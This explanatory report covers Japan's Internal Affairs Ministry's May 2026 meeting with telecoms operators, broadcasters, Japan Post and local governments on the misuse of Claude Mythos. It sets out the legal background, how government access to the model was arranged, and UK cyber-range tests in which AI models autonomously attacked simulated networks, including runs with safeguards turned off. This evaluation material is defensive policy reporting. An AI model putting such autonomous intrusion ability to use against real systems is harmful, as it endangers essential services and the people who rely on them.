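# Japan's Internal Affairs Ministry and the defence of telecoms, broadcasters and local governments against misuse of Claude Mythos

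## Background: the ministry, its sectors and how Japan protects essential services

On 21 May 2026 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications met representatives of telecoms companies, broadcasters, Japan Post and local governments to prepare for the misuse of AI models that are good at finding flaws in computer systems. Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, had prompted the concern, and the ministry reaffirmed plans to cooperate more closely with these operators against such risks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures*. The operators carry the country's phone calls, news, mail and public records, so an attack on one can stop a service that millions of people use every day.

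Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026, but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that day that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a small group of partners access through Project Glasswing so that the software industry had time to prepare. Japanese officials described the partners as big technology firms, critical infrastructure and the like, in a summary in the health ministry's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*.

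A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use to break in, steal information or halt a service. The lawyer Watanabe (2026) explains in *能動的サイバー防御法の全体像と上場会社の実務対応* that the flaw may lie in a system's settings as well as in its code. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. The maker has to write it, and every organisation that uses the software then has to install it, sometimes on machines it cannot freely switch off. Until an organisation installs the patch, anyone who knows of the flaw can try to use it against that organisation.

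The Japanese government uses the term "high-performance AI" for models with strong cybersecurity abilities, with Claude Mythos Preview as the first example. The definition comes from the National Cybersecurity Office's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), a warning that nine government bodies, including the ministry, issued to operators of essential services on 18 May 2026. The nine bodies expected the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its misuse to become extremely short, and operators to face many vulnerabilities at once. They also saw a benefit for defenders, because software makers can use the same models to repair flaws sooner and operators can use them to detect attacks. They therefore wanted operators to prepare for misuse and to use such models in their own defence. The warning was part of Project YATA-Shield, a government-wide package of measures on AI and cybersecurity.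 Ministries and agencies adopted the package the same day, at their first joint meeting on the subject, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

### Phones, television, the post and town halls under one ministry

The ministry has an unusually mixed remit. Its priorities for 2025, reprinted in the Telecommunications Carriers Association's *情報通信政策をめぐる行政の動き* (2025), include stronger telecoms and broadcasting networks, local government revenue, the universal postal service, firefighting, official statistics and voter education.

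The reason is a merger in January 2001, when the government combined three bodies into one. The Ministry of Home Affairs had handled prefectures and municipalities, the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications had handled phones, broadcasting and the mail, and the Management and Coordination Agency had handled the running of the central government itself. Cybersecurity had little to do with the merger, but it meant that in May 2026 a single minister could put the same requests to all four groups at one meeting. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the minister at the time, had taken office in October 2025. In a New Year message, Hayashi (2026) described himself as responsible for "a wide range of administrative areas".

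The ministry oversees these services but does not run them. Private companies operate the phone networks and commercial channels, NHK is the public broadcaster, Japan Post Co. delivers the mail, and elected governors and mayors head the local governments.

The ministry has a further interest in telecoms companies because their networks are an essential service in their own right, as electricity is, and also carry attacks on everyone else. Nakamura (2025), in *AIとクラウドのセキュリティ確保に向けた取組*, described both roles on behalf of the ministry's cybersecurity office. His slides include measurements by the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute that works closely with the ministry. NICT counted about 63 billion packets (the small units in which networks carry data) of attack-related traffic in 2015 and about 686 billion in 2024. Packet counts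 are a rough gauge, since one automated campaign can send enormous numbers of them and most do no harm. The same slide also lists cases, which are more informative, including the hacking group Salt Typhoon's 2024 intrusions into the systems of government bodies and telecoms carriers in several countries.

NICT also trains people outside the telecoms industry. In its CYDER exercise, IT staff from government bodies, local governments and infrastructure operators work through a simulated attack on real equipment, from detection to recovery. The ministry's annual white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), reports 3,989 participants in fiscal 2025 and more than 29,000 since 2017.

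### The centre coordinates and each ministry deals with its own sectors

The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, a committee of ministers, is Japan's top cybersecurity body. The government reorganised it in July 2025. The prime minister now chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for cyber security are the deputies, and every minister is a member. In the same month the government turned its older cybersecurity centre into the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO), part of the Cabinet Secretariat. The NCO is the headquarters' secretariat and coordinates policy across ministries. Its head is also a deputy head of the National Security Secretariat, which supports the government's security policy, so the two staffs work closely together.

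The NCO leaves day-to-day dealings with phone companies or hospitals to others. In Nakamura's chart of the system, five ministries and agencies divide fifteen sectors of critical infrastructure between them:

| Ministry or agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Internal Affairs and Communications | information and communications; government and administrative services |
| Financial Services Agency | finance |
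| Health, Labour and Welfare | medicine |
| Economy, Trade and Industry | electricity, gas, chemicals, credit cards, oil |
| Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism | railways, aviation, logistics, water, airports, ports |

An operator that notices an attack, or signs that one is coming, tells the ministry in charge of its sector, which passes the information to the NCO. The NCO sends warnings back by the same route. Each sector also has a CEPTOAR, a body through which its operators and the government share security information.

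The response to Mythos followed this pattern. The centre issued the package and the notice on Monday 18 May. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications raised the matter with its own sectors on Thursday 21 May. By 28 May the transport ministry (国土交通省) had passed the same requests to its sectors, with a reminder that a network cut off from the internet is not necessarily safe. Work in finance started earlier because the government planned to begin there and then extend the work to other fields.

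### The 2025 law on cyber response capability

Alongside this coordination Japan has a new statute, which many lawyers call the active cyber defence law. Its origin is the National Security Strategy of 2022, in which the cabinet set the goal of matching or surpassing the main Western countries in cyber response. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the law on 16 May 2025 together with a companion act that adjusts existing laws. Its parts, which the law firm Miyake outlines in *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026) and Watanabe in his slides, are in brief:

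- Analysis: the government gathers and studies information about cyberattacks.
- Sharing: the government and private operators exchange that information.
- Traffic data: the government may use certain data about communications, under rules that start in a separate phase.
- Countermeasures: the police and the Self-Defence Forces may gain access to computers behind an attack and disable them.
- Operators' duties: from 1 October 2026 certain designated companies must register important computers and report intrusions.
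- Suppliers: makers of equipment, software and cloud services have a role in dealing with vulnerabilities in their products.

When Hayashi met the operators in May 2026, then, the duties to register and report were more than four months away.

### Two lists of essential services

Japan has two official lists of essential services. Both had fifteen sectors in May 2026, but the lists serve different purposes and their sectors differ.

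The fifteen sectors in Nakamura's chart come from the Cybersecurity Action Plan for Critical Infrastructure, which the Strategic Headquarters approved in June 2022 and revised in March 2024 (the ministry's *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*). The plan covers sectors whose failure could seriously harm people's lives and the economy. Telecoms, broadcasting and cable television make up the information and communications sector, while local governments come under government and administrative services. The plan has no postal sector. The headquarters revised parts of the plan again on 31 July 2026, when it adopted a common cybersecurity standard for critical infrastructure, as the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa (2026) describe in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*.

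The other list is based on the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. The act originally focused on equipment, because the government wanted to stop anyone abroad from using a supplier or maintenance contractor to disrupt services in Japan. According to the Cabinet Office's *System for Ensuring Stable Provision of Specified Essential Infrastructure Services* (2025), the act fixes the sectors, and a cabinet order specifies which businesses within each sector count. The minister in charge then sets criteria and designates individual companies, whose names the government publishes. For example, the Cabinet Office's list of designated operators, *特定社会基盤事業者として指定された者* (2024), includes all ten regional electricity grid companies, but a power producer qualifies only if it owns a generating facility of at least 500,000 kilowatts.

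A designated company must send the government a plan before it installs critical equipment or hires an outside firm to maintain it. Officials normally have 30 days to screen the plan, though they can shorten or extend that period. If they see a high risk of interference from abroad, they can recommend or order changes. The screening began in May 2024 with fourteen sectors, and port transport became the fifteenth in April 2025. The Diet had amended the act by June 2026, but the Cabinet Office still described the system as covering fifteen businesses when it invited companies to briefings on the changes (*経済安全保障説明会のご案内* (2026)).

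This second list now matters for cybersecurity in general, because the 2025 law builds on it. Watanabe advises companies to check first whether the government has designated them under the Economic Security Promotion Act, and then whether they use the kinds of computer that the 2025 law covers. Only companies that meet both conditions have the duties that start in October 2026.

The ministry's four groups stand on the lists as follows:

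| Group | Action plan for critical infrastructure | Economic Security Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Yes, within information and communications | Yes, as a separate sector |
| Broadcasting | Yes, within information and communications | Yes, as a separate sector |
| Post | No | Yes, as a separate sector |
| Local government | Yes, within government and administrative services | No |

Most of the remaining sectors match. The act splits the plan's logistics sector into trucking and international sea cargo, and in the 2025 version it left out medicine and chemicals as well as government services. For telecoms companies and broadcasters the difference between the lists is mostly one of size, since every carrier or station belongs to a sector on both but only those that meet the ministry's criteria receive a designation. For local governments it is larger. The government counts them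 as critical infrastructure and sends them its warnings, yet a town hall as such cannot be a designated operator, so the new duties to register computers and report intrusions pass it by. (A municipal waterworks can be another matter, because water is one of the act's sectors.)

Japan Post is the reverse case. The action plan does not cover postal service, but the Economic Security Promotion Act does, which probably explains why Japan Post was at the meeting. The ministry's guide for the sector, *郵便分野における経済安全保障推進法の特定社会基盤役務の安定的な提供の確保に関する制度の解説* (2024), identifies the equipment concerned as the system that centrally manages mail delivery addresses. The nine government bodies also drew on both lists when they wrote the 18 May notice. In a footnote, they addressed it to operators and local governments under the action plan, companies designated under the act, and the defence industry. The recipients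 therefore included any designated postal operator.

That is probably how Japan Post came to be invited, although the ministry's 2026 white paper gives no reason and describes the meeting only as one for communications, local administration and the post. Designation cannot have been the only criterion, because the ministry also invited NICT, which does research and training, and postal services would have been within Hayashi's remit even without a designation.

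## The meeting of 21 May 2026

Hayashi met the operators 44 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The Japanese government took most of its public steps towards the meeting in the last nine of those days.

### From the prime minister's instruction to the meeting

On 12 May, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an informal meeting of her cabinet to take cybersecurity measures as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. She asked Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for digital transformation and cybersecurity, to compile them. Matsumoto told reporters afterwards that Japan had to keep people from using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and break into its systems.

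The ministry had already announced a related study group on 8 May, in *Holding of the "Study Group on Measures Against Sophisticated and Complex Cyberattacks"* (2026), to consider what telecoms carriers and others should do to ensure cybersecurity. The task was broad, and the ministry would have had reason to take it on without Mythos.

On Thursday 14 May Takaichi met Masaaki Taira, head of the cybersecurity headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). She told him that finding vulnerabilities was "a race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time": Japan's Takaichi* (2026). Taira brought her the LDP's proposal, *国家安全保障戦略等改定や日本成長戦略策定に向けた提言* (2026). It mostly concerns longer-term policy, such as the coming revision of the National Security Strategy, and covers Mythos in a two-page annex.

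In the annex, which helps to explain the hurry, the party cited a prediction that open models as good as Mythos were only a few months away. Anyone can download and run an open model, so Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos would no longer offer much protection. The party wanted to start with finance, because banks' systems are closely interconnected, work in real time and make likely targets. The National Cybersecurity Office and the ministries in charge of other sectors would then extend the approach. For local governments' systems, the party named the Digital Agency, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and other bodies concerned.

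The government adopted its package on Monday 18 May, six days after Takaichi asked for one. Its outline is very close to that of the LDP's annex. In the transport ministry's summary of the package, the five measures on finding and repairing vulnerabilities come in the same order as in the annex. Officials and the party probably worked on the two texts side by side.

Jiji Press lists senior officials from five bodies, including the police, the financial regulator and the Defence Ministry, at the meeting that adopted the package. It does not list the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but the ministry signed the accompanying notice to operators. Three days later, Hayashi raised the matter with the sectors his ministry oversees.

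Takahiro Anno, the leader of the opposition party Team Mirai, thought the government had been slow. He pointed out on 14 May that the British government had called on financial institutions to act about a week after Anthropic's announcement, as Jiji Press reported, whereas Prime Minister Takaichi gave her instruction after five weeks. Telecoms companies and local governments then waited another nine days for their meeting. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos limited the harm that a delay could do. But the restrictions were meant to give defenders time, and Japan let several weeks pass before Takaichi gave the order, so Anno's criticism seems fair to that extent.

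### What Hayashi asked of the operators

Jiji Press names five participants in the 21 May meeting: the Telecommunications Carriers Association, the Japan Commercial Broadcasters Association, NHK, Japan Post Co. and the National Governors' Association. There were probably others, since Jiji Press gives the five as examples and the ministry had also invited the research institute NICT. The three associations represented phone companies, commercial stations and Japan's 47 prefectures, while NHK and Japan Post run services themselves.

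Hayashi told the participants that local governments, carriers and broadcasters were "very important sectors supporting people's lives and socioeconomic activities". He called on them to do more to prevent service disruptions and information leaks.

People notice a disruption at once, because their phones stop working or the town hall cannot issue a certificate. In a leak, the service may run normally while an intruder copies subscribers' or residents' records, and the operator may not find out for months, if ever. Preventing disruptions and preventing leaks can also conflict. Prompt patching closes holes that could leak data, but installing a patch may require a restart, and a faulty patch can itself bring a service down. An operator that takes both of Hayashi's requests seriously therefore has to decide which machines it can interrupt, and when.

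Jiji Press mentions no deadline or target and does not report how the participants replied. The ministry's English-language list of announcements for May, *Press Release 2026 May* (2026), has 19 entries, including a memorandum with Moldova and a digital dialogue with Singapore, but none for the meeting. The transport ministry's record of its equivalent meeting a week later is much fuller.

### The transport ministry's meeting on 28 May

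The transport minister, Yasushi Kaneko, met six sector bodies on Thursday 28 May, from 15:00 to 15:30. According to the transport ministry's announcement, they represented scheduled airlines, airports and their terminal buildings, railway electrical engineering, waterworks, logistics and port transport. The ministry called the meeting a public-private dialogue and said it was intended to reach a shared understanding of the problem.

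The half-hour meeting left little time for dialogue. Under the agenda, Kaneko was to speak at the start and end, with a presentation by his officials and an exchange of views in between. Even with the full half hour, the six bodies could have spoken for only five minutes each. Participants received the detail in writing, in the officials' slides, the package, the notices to operators and to software makers, and a list of examples of government support.

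In their slides, the officials asked operators, among other things, to treat cybersecurity as a necessary investment, fund and staff it, and promptly report attacks or signs of them. The press could film only Kaneko's closing remarks, but officials planned to brief reporters at 16:00. The transport ministry also posted the notice to operators on its website so that companies outside the critical infrastructure sectors could use it.

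Hayashi's meeting was probably similar, since both ministers were following up the same package and notice and dealt largely with sector bodies. A short meeting is a poor place to work out how a carrier should patch its network, but a minister's request in person can give security staff something to cite when they ask their board for money.

The financial sector had a more substantial arrangement, a working group of officials and companies that included the developer of Mythos and could meet again to follow up on its members' promises. The Financial Services Agency held the group's first meeting on 14 May, the day of Taira's visit to Takaichi. According to Jiji Press, the participants included the Bank of Japan, the stock exchange operator Japan Exchange Group, the three largest banks and Anthropic's Japan office. The banks were trying to obtain access to Mythos at the time.

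By contrast, neither Jiji Press' five names for 21 May nor the transport ministry's list for 28 May includes an AI developer or a major software maker. Taira regarded such companies as essential. "We must involve Big Tech," he said in an interview published two days before Hayashi's meeting, in Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026). He had a point, because phone companies and prefectures depend on software makers for patches. The government approached the makers separately, in the notice that the transport ministry handed out with its slides. Operators with questions about a particular product would have had to ask its maker after the meeting.

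### What a request through associations can achieve

Hayashi made a request on 21 May. Jiji Press mentions no new legal duty, and the documents issued around the time of the meeting are also worded as requests. In the National Cybersecurity Office's notice of 18 May, the nine government bodies end their introduction with *onegai shimasu*, the ordinary polite Japanese phrase for making a request. Transport ministry officials used the related noun, *onegai*, as the heading for their list of what operators should do.

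The ministry often works like this, as it did in its campaign against phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords and other details). On 1 September 2025 Hironobu Yumoto, the head of its telecoms bureau, wrote to the chairmen of four industry associations. In the letter, *フィッシングメール対策の強化について* (2025), he set out three points and asked the associations to pass them on to their members. Three weeks later he and his colleagues met carriers and the same four associations, and on 9 October the ministry published the outcome as *Results of Opinion Exchange Meeting with Telecommunications Carriers Associations* (2025).

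The ministry sent another request through the associations on 29 July 2026, this time about fraud. Losses from these types of fraud had reached a record 325.7 billion yen in 2025, according to the ministry's *Request for Strengthening Countermeasures to Prevent Victimization by Special Fraud* (2026). Carriers were used to receiving requests in this form well before Mythos, and kept receiving them on other subjects afterwards.

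The method's advantage is speed. Hayashi met the operators three days after the government adopted its package. By contrast, operators' duties under the law on cyber response capability were to start more than 16 months after the Diet passed it. If attackers were to have open models as good as Mythos within months, as the LDP's annex predicted, a new law on the same timetable would have come too late to help with the first attacks.

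A request can also reach operators that no single law covers. Local governments and Japan Post are on different official lists of essential services, but Hayashi could address all the operators without first settling which scheme covered each one. The associations are already in contact with their members, so the ministry could reach many companies through a handful of organisations.

However, an association can only pass a request on to its members. It cannot make them replace an old server or hire a security engineer, and in 2025 Yumoto asked the four associations only to inform their members. According to the transport ministry's summary, the package did provide for checks on what operators had done. Such checks can show the government which operators have fallen behind, but they do not oblige those operators to catch up, because the measures are voluntary.

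Small operators are the most likely to miss a message sent this way. In telecoms, the ministry had dealt with four associations over phishing: the Telecommunications Carriers Association, the Telecom Services Association, the Japan Internet Providers Association and the Japan Cable and Telecommunications Association. Jiji Press names only the Telecommunications Carriers Association as attending on 21 May, though the other three may also have attended. All four sent observers to the first session of the ministry's study group on 29 May, according to the minutes, so the associations for internet providers and cable companies were in touch with the ministry's cybersecurity staff within eight days. A provider that belonged to none of the four would still have had to learn of the request another way, such as from the press.

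The gap in representation was wider for local government. The National Governors' Association represents prefectures, but Japan also has more than 1,700 municipalities, which keep resident registers and run their own systems. A governor can encourage a mayor to improve security but is not the mayor's superior. Jiji Press names no association of mayors among the participants, though its list is not complete.

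On 10 July, Hayashi told the government's AI Strategy Headquarters that his ministry's tasks included strengthening cybersecurity for communications and other critical infrastructure under Project YATA-Shield, according to the minutes. On 4 August, he wrote to governors and mayors, urging them to show strong leadership in securing their systems and devices and to find the budget and staff with help from the central government, as reported in Jiji Press' *Japanese Local Govts Asked to Bolster Cybersecurity*.

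Hayashi was responding to a series of cyberattacks as well as to advances in AI, so the letter is not proof that the request in May had failed. Jiji Press mentions a July attack that caused a system failure at the food maker Nichirei. But the letter did deal with the problem of reach, because it went to every mayor without relying on an association to pass it on.

It could do less about a lack of resources. In the main part of its May proposal, the LDP had noted that local governments, like small companies, hospitals and universities, tend to struggle to protect themselves individually, and it wanted them to share staff, expertise and systems. A small town with one or two IT employees may be unable to install patches as fast as software makers release them, even if it agrees with everything a minister asks.

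## What Claude Mythos can do and who in Japan may use it

AI models such as Claude Mythos help both software makers and attackers find software flaws faster. Whether a phone company or a town hall becomes safer depends on which steps between finding a flaw and fixing it become shorter, and for whom.

### The race between discovery and repair

An attacker who finds a flaw before the software's maker does can use it until somebody notices. Even when a defender finds the flaw first, attackers can learn of it when the maker releases a patch, and then target organisations that have not yet installed the patch.

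An attacker who finds a flaw in software still needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to make the software do something it should not allow. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits. It was less sure how much better the model is at finding flaws, since earlier models were already good at that.

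The table shows roughly how such models change each interval:

| Interval | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Until someone finds the flaw | Shorter | Shorter, and makers can search before they release the software |
| From finding the flaw to proving that it is usable | Much shorter | Much shorter, so staff waste less time on false alarms |
| From the report of a flaw to a patch | No equivalent step | Shorter, if the maker uses AI to write and check the repair |
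| From the patch to its installation | Less time needed to prepare an attack on latecomers | Little change |

Installing patches is the difficult step for the operators that Hayashi met, because it can interrupt a service. AI can help their staff decide which patches are urgent, but it doesn't remove that risk.

The number of flaws to deal with has also risen. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 than in its 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. In November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,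 warns cyber chief* (2026).

Mythos's abilities may not be the only reason so many flaws were found. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and a search on that scale would probably have found many flaws with an older model too. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced than those tools. The cause makes little difference to operators, who have to install the patches either way.

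### The British tests of Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the evaluation that the nine Japanese government bodies cited in their notice of 18 May. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test it used. In the first, a model had to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

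Such tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to carry out many steps in sequence. The institute therefore also used simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that human experts would need 20 hours for the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

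Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment. The failure was weak evidence about the model's skill with such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

The ranges were easier than many real targets. They had no security staff or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also started with network access, which a real attacker must first obtain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once inside, but the institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. On that evidence, a small town hall had more reason to worry than a national carrier with a large security team.

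The April figures were out of date within weeks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defences in that test either. The institute saw such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work, which suggests that other developers will produce them without trying to.

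The same institute tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. The estimate is weaker for the longest tasks, because the institute had only six that take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure its limit.

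Epoch AI reached a similar view by combining about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a margin of error from three to 13 months. According to Epoch AI, some people thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 because several early comparisons used a weaker, preliminary version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum score.

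### A better-secured network falls in December

Nobody was defending the networks in the spring tests. In a well-run company, software would flag the strange activity, and staff could cut off the affected machines long before an intruder reached step 32. The institute accepted this limitation of its results and built harder ranges.

On 1 December 2026 it reported on the hardest, Zero Energy, in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had stronger security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. They spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Three OpenAI models then tried to break in without human help:

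| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to test their ideas, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

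The objection is still partly right. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that there was still no security team watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. OpenAI's safeguards to stop customers from using the models for attacks were also off. A member of the public could not expect the same results from the version on sale.

Tests on real products have more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes how models performed when set to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on a separate Irregular test of complete attacks. On a test with the same name, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2% and its June successor, Mythos 5, at 36.7%.

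Even so, the objection has become a poor basis for planning. In less than eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten on a weak network to twelve in twelve on a hardened one. A carrier whose staff watch its network day and night still has a defence that the institute has not tested, but when a town hall's only IT employee goes home in the evening, its network resembles the ones in the tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to the results.

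The attacks seen in autumn 2026 look more ordinary. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used widely available hacking software with cheap open models, or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Operators who patched known flaws and controlled their passwords would therefore have blocked many of these attacks, even without access to a model like Mythos.

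### Project Glasswing and other limits on access

Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by choosing who may use their strongest models. Anthropic initially admitted about 50 companies and organisations to Project Glasswing. OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to certain users whose identity it had verified, according to the Japanese health ministry's (厚生労働省) summary of Project YATA-Shield.

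The partners' reports suggest that the head start had some value. The security firm Palo Alto Networks reported doing a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks with Mythos Preview and other leading models. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Both accounts are in Epoch AI's review. Anthropic chose both companies as partners, so the curl maintainers' less favourable assessment is useful for balance.

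Restrictions can delay misuse for only a limited time. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on security tasks, and it later measured a smaller gap. It warned that this did not show how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. The LDP's prediction in May that open models would catch up within a few months was therefore possible but far from certain.

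Access also became a matter of national interest. In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (2026), Miho Tanabe, an economist at the Daiwa Institute of Research, treated Mythos as an example of AI models becoming strategic assets. A Japanese bank that wanted to check its systems with Mythos needed a US company's consent, and in practice the Japanese government raised the matter with the US government.

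Anthropic had changed the arrangement by the end of the year. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Because the general public can use the underlying model, protection against misuse depends much more on how well the safeguards work. The UK institute's December report covers only OpenAI's models, so it has no comparable result for Mythos 5.2.

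### How the Japanese government and banks obtained Mythos

Japan was negotiating with Anthropic by early May, according to the OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026). VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI* reported that the government had also begun preparing a technical environment to run the model if the talks succeeded. Matsumoto, the cybersecurity minister, was discussing the negotiations with the United States.

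The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, in Tokyo on 12 May and told her of a plan to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access to Claude Mythos within two weeks. Katayama made this public on 22 May, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026). When Hayashi met the telecoms companies and broadcasters on 21 May, the government already had a promise of access but had not announced it.

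On 12 May, Katayama also announced the financial sector's working group. Its 36 members included internet banks and the Japanese units of OpenAI and Anthropic. Osamu Terai, the chief information security officer of Mizuho Financial Group, chaired it. The group's tasks were to work out what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, how to defend systems, and how to cope if an attack gets through (Okasaka, 2026, *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*).

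On 22 May, the Financial Services Agency (FSA) told financial institutions that they should be ready to shut down their own systems if thorough protection could not prevent an attack, and that top management should treat the matter as a company-wide issue. A bank can suspend online transfers for a few hours, inconveniencing its customers. The choice is harder for a phone company because switching off its network also cuts off emergency calls.

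Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, met Taira in Tokyo on 15 May and said the company hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026).

On 2 June, three weeks after Bessent's conversation with Katayama, Anthropic announced that it had given access to about 150 more companies and organisations in more than 15 countries. Katayama told reporters that these included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). Academic Jobs, a higher-education jobs site, had named Japan's three largest banks, Mitsubishi UFJ, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, as the expected recipients. The banks had come first in the government's planning, but Katayama announced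 their access and the government's on the same day.

Matsumoto welcomed the news on 3 June as "a major step forward". The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with the companies concerned and IT firms on software repairs, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*. Matsumoto declined to discuss what Japan was paying or how the work was going. He also insisted that the country's defence would not rely on Mythos alone and mentioned talks with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*, which reproduces his remarks from the Japanese press.

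### No sign of access for telecoms, broadcasters or local governments

There is no public evidence that any Japanese telecoms company, broadcaster or local government has received access to Mythos. Asia News Network reported that when the June access began, the government did not disclose whether companies outside finance had it. Some may have obtained it quietly, since neither Anthropic nor the government published a full list of Japanese users.

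Katayama said on 2 June that ministers had specifically mentioned critical infrastructure sectors in their talks with other governments. She understood that such sectors were "also included", according to the translated transcript from the FSA (2026). She may have meant that they were included in the talks, in the access or in both. She made clear that she was not acting on those sectors' behalf, so the ministries in charge of them would have had to make the case themselves.

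After meeting Anthropic executives again in early June, Taira urged the government to consider how to widen access to the technology. In the May interview with Jiji Press, he had argued that developers were starting to reserve their strongest models for trusted partners and that Japan had to be one of them. He described the LDP's three and a half years of contact with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as a start. But he said the prime minister's office also had to work with the White House, because the risks now extended to diplomacy and security, which companies could not judge alone.

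For infrastructure beyond finance, Taira suggested using the public-private council for active cyberdefence, with the National Cybersecurity Office leading and the Japan AI Safety Institute helping. Operators could then share in the results without each having to obtain the model, as they could under the planned extension of the financial sector's work to other fields.

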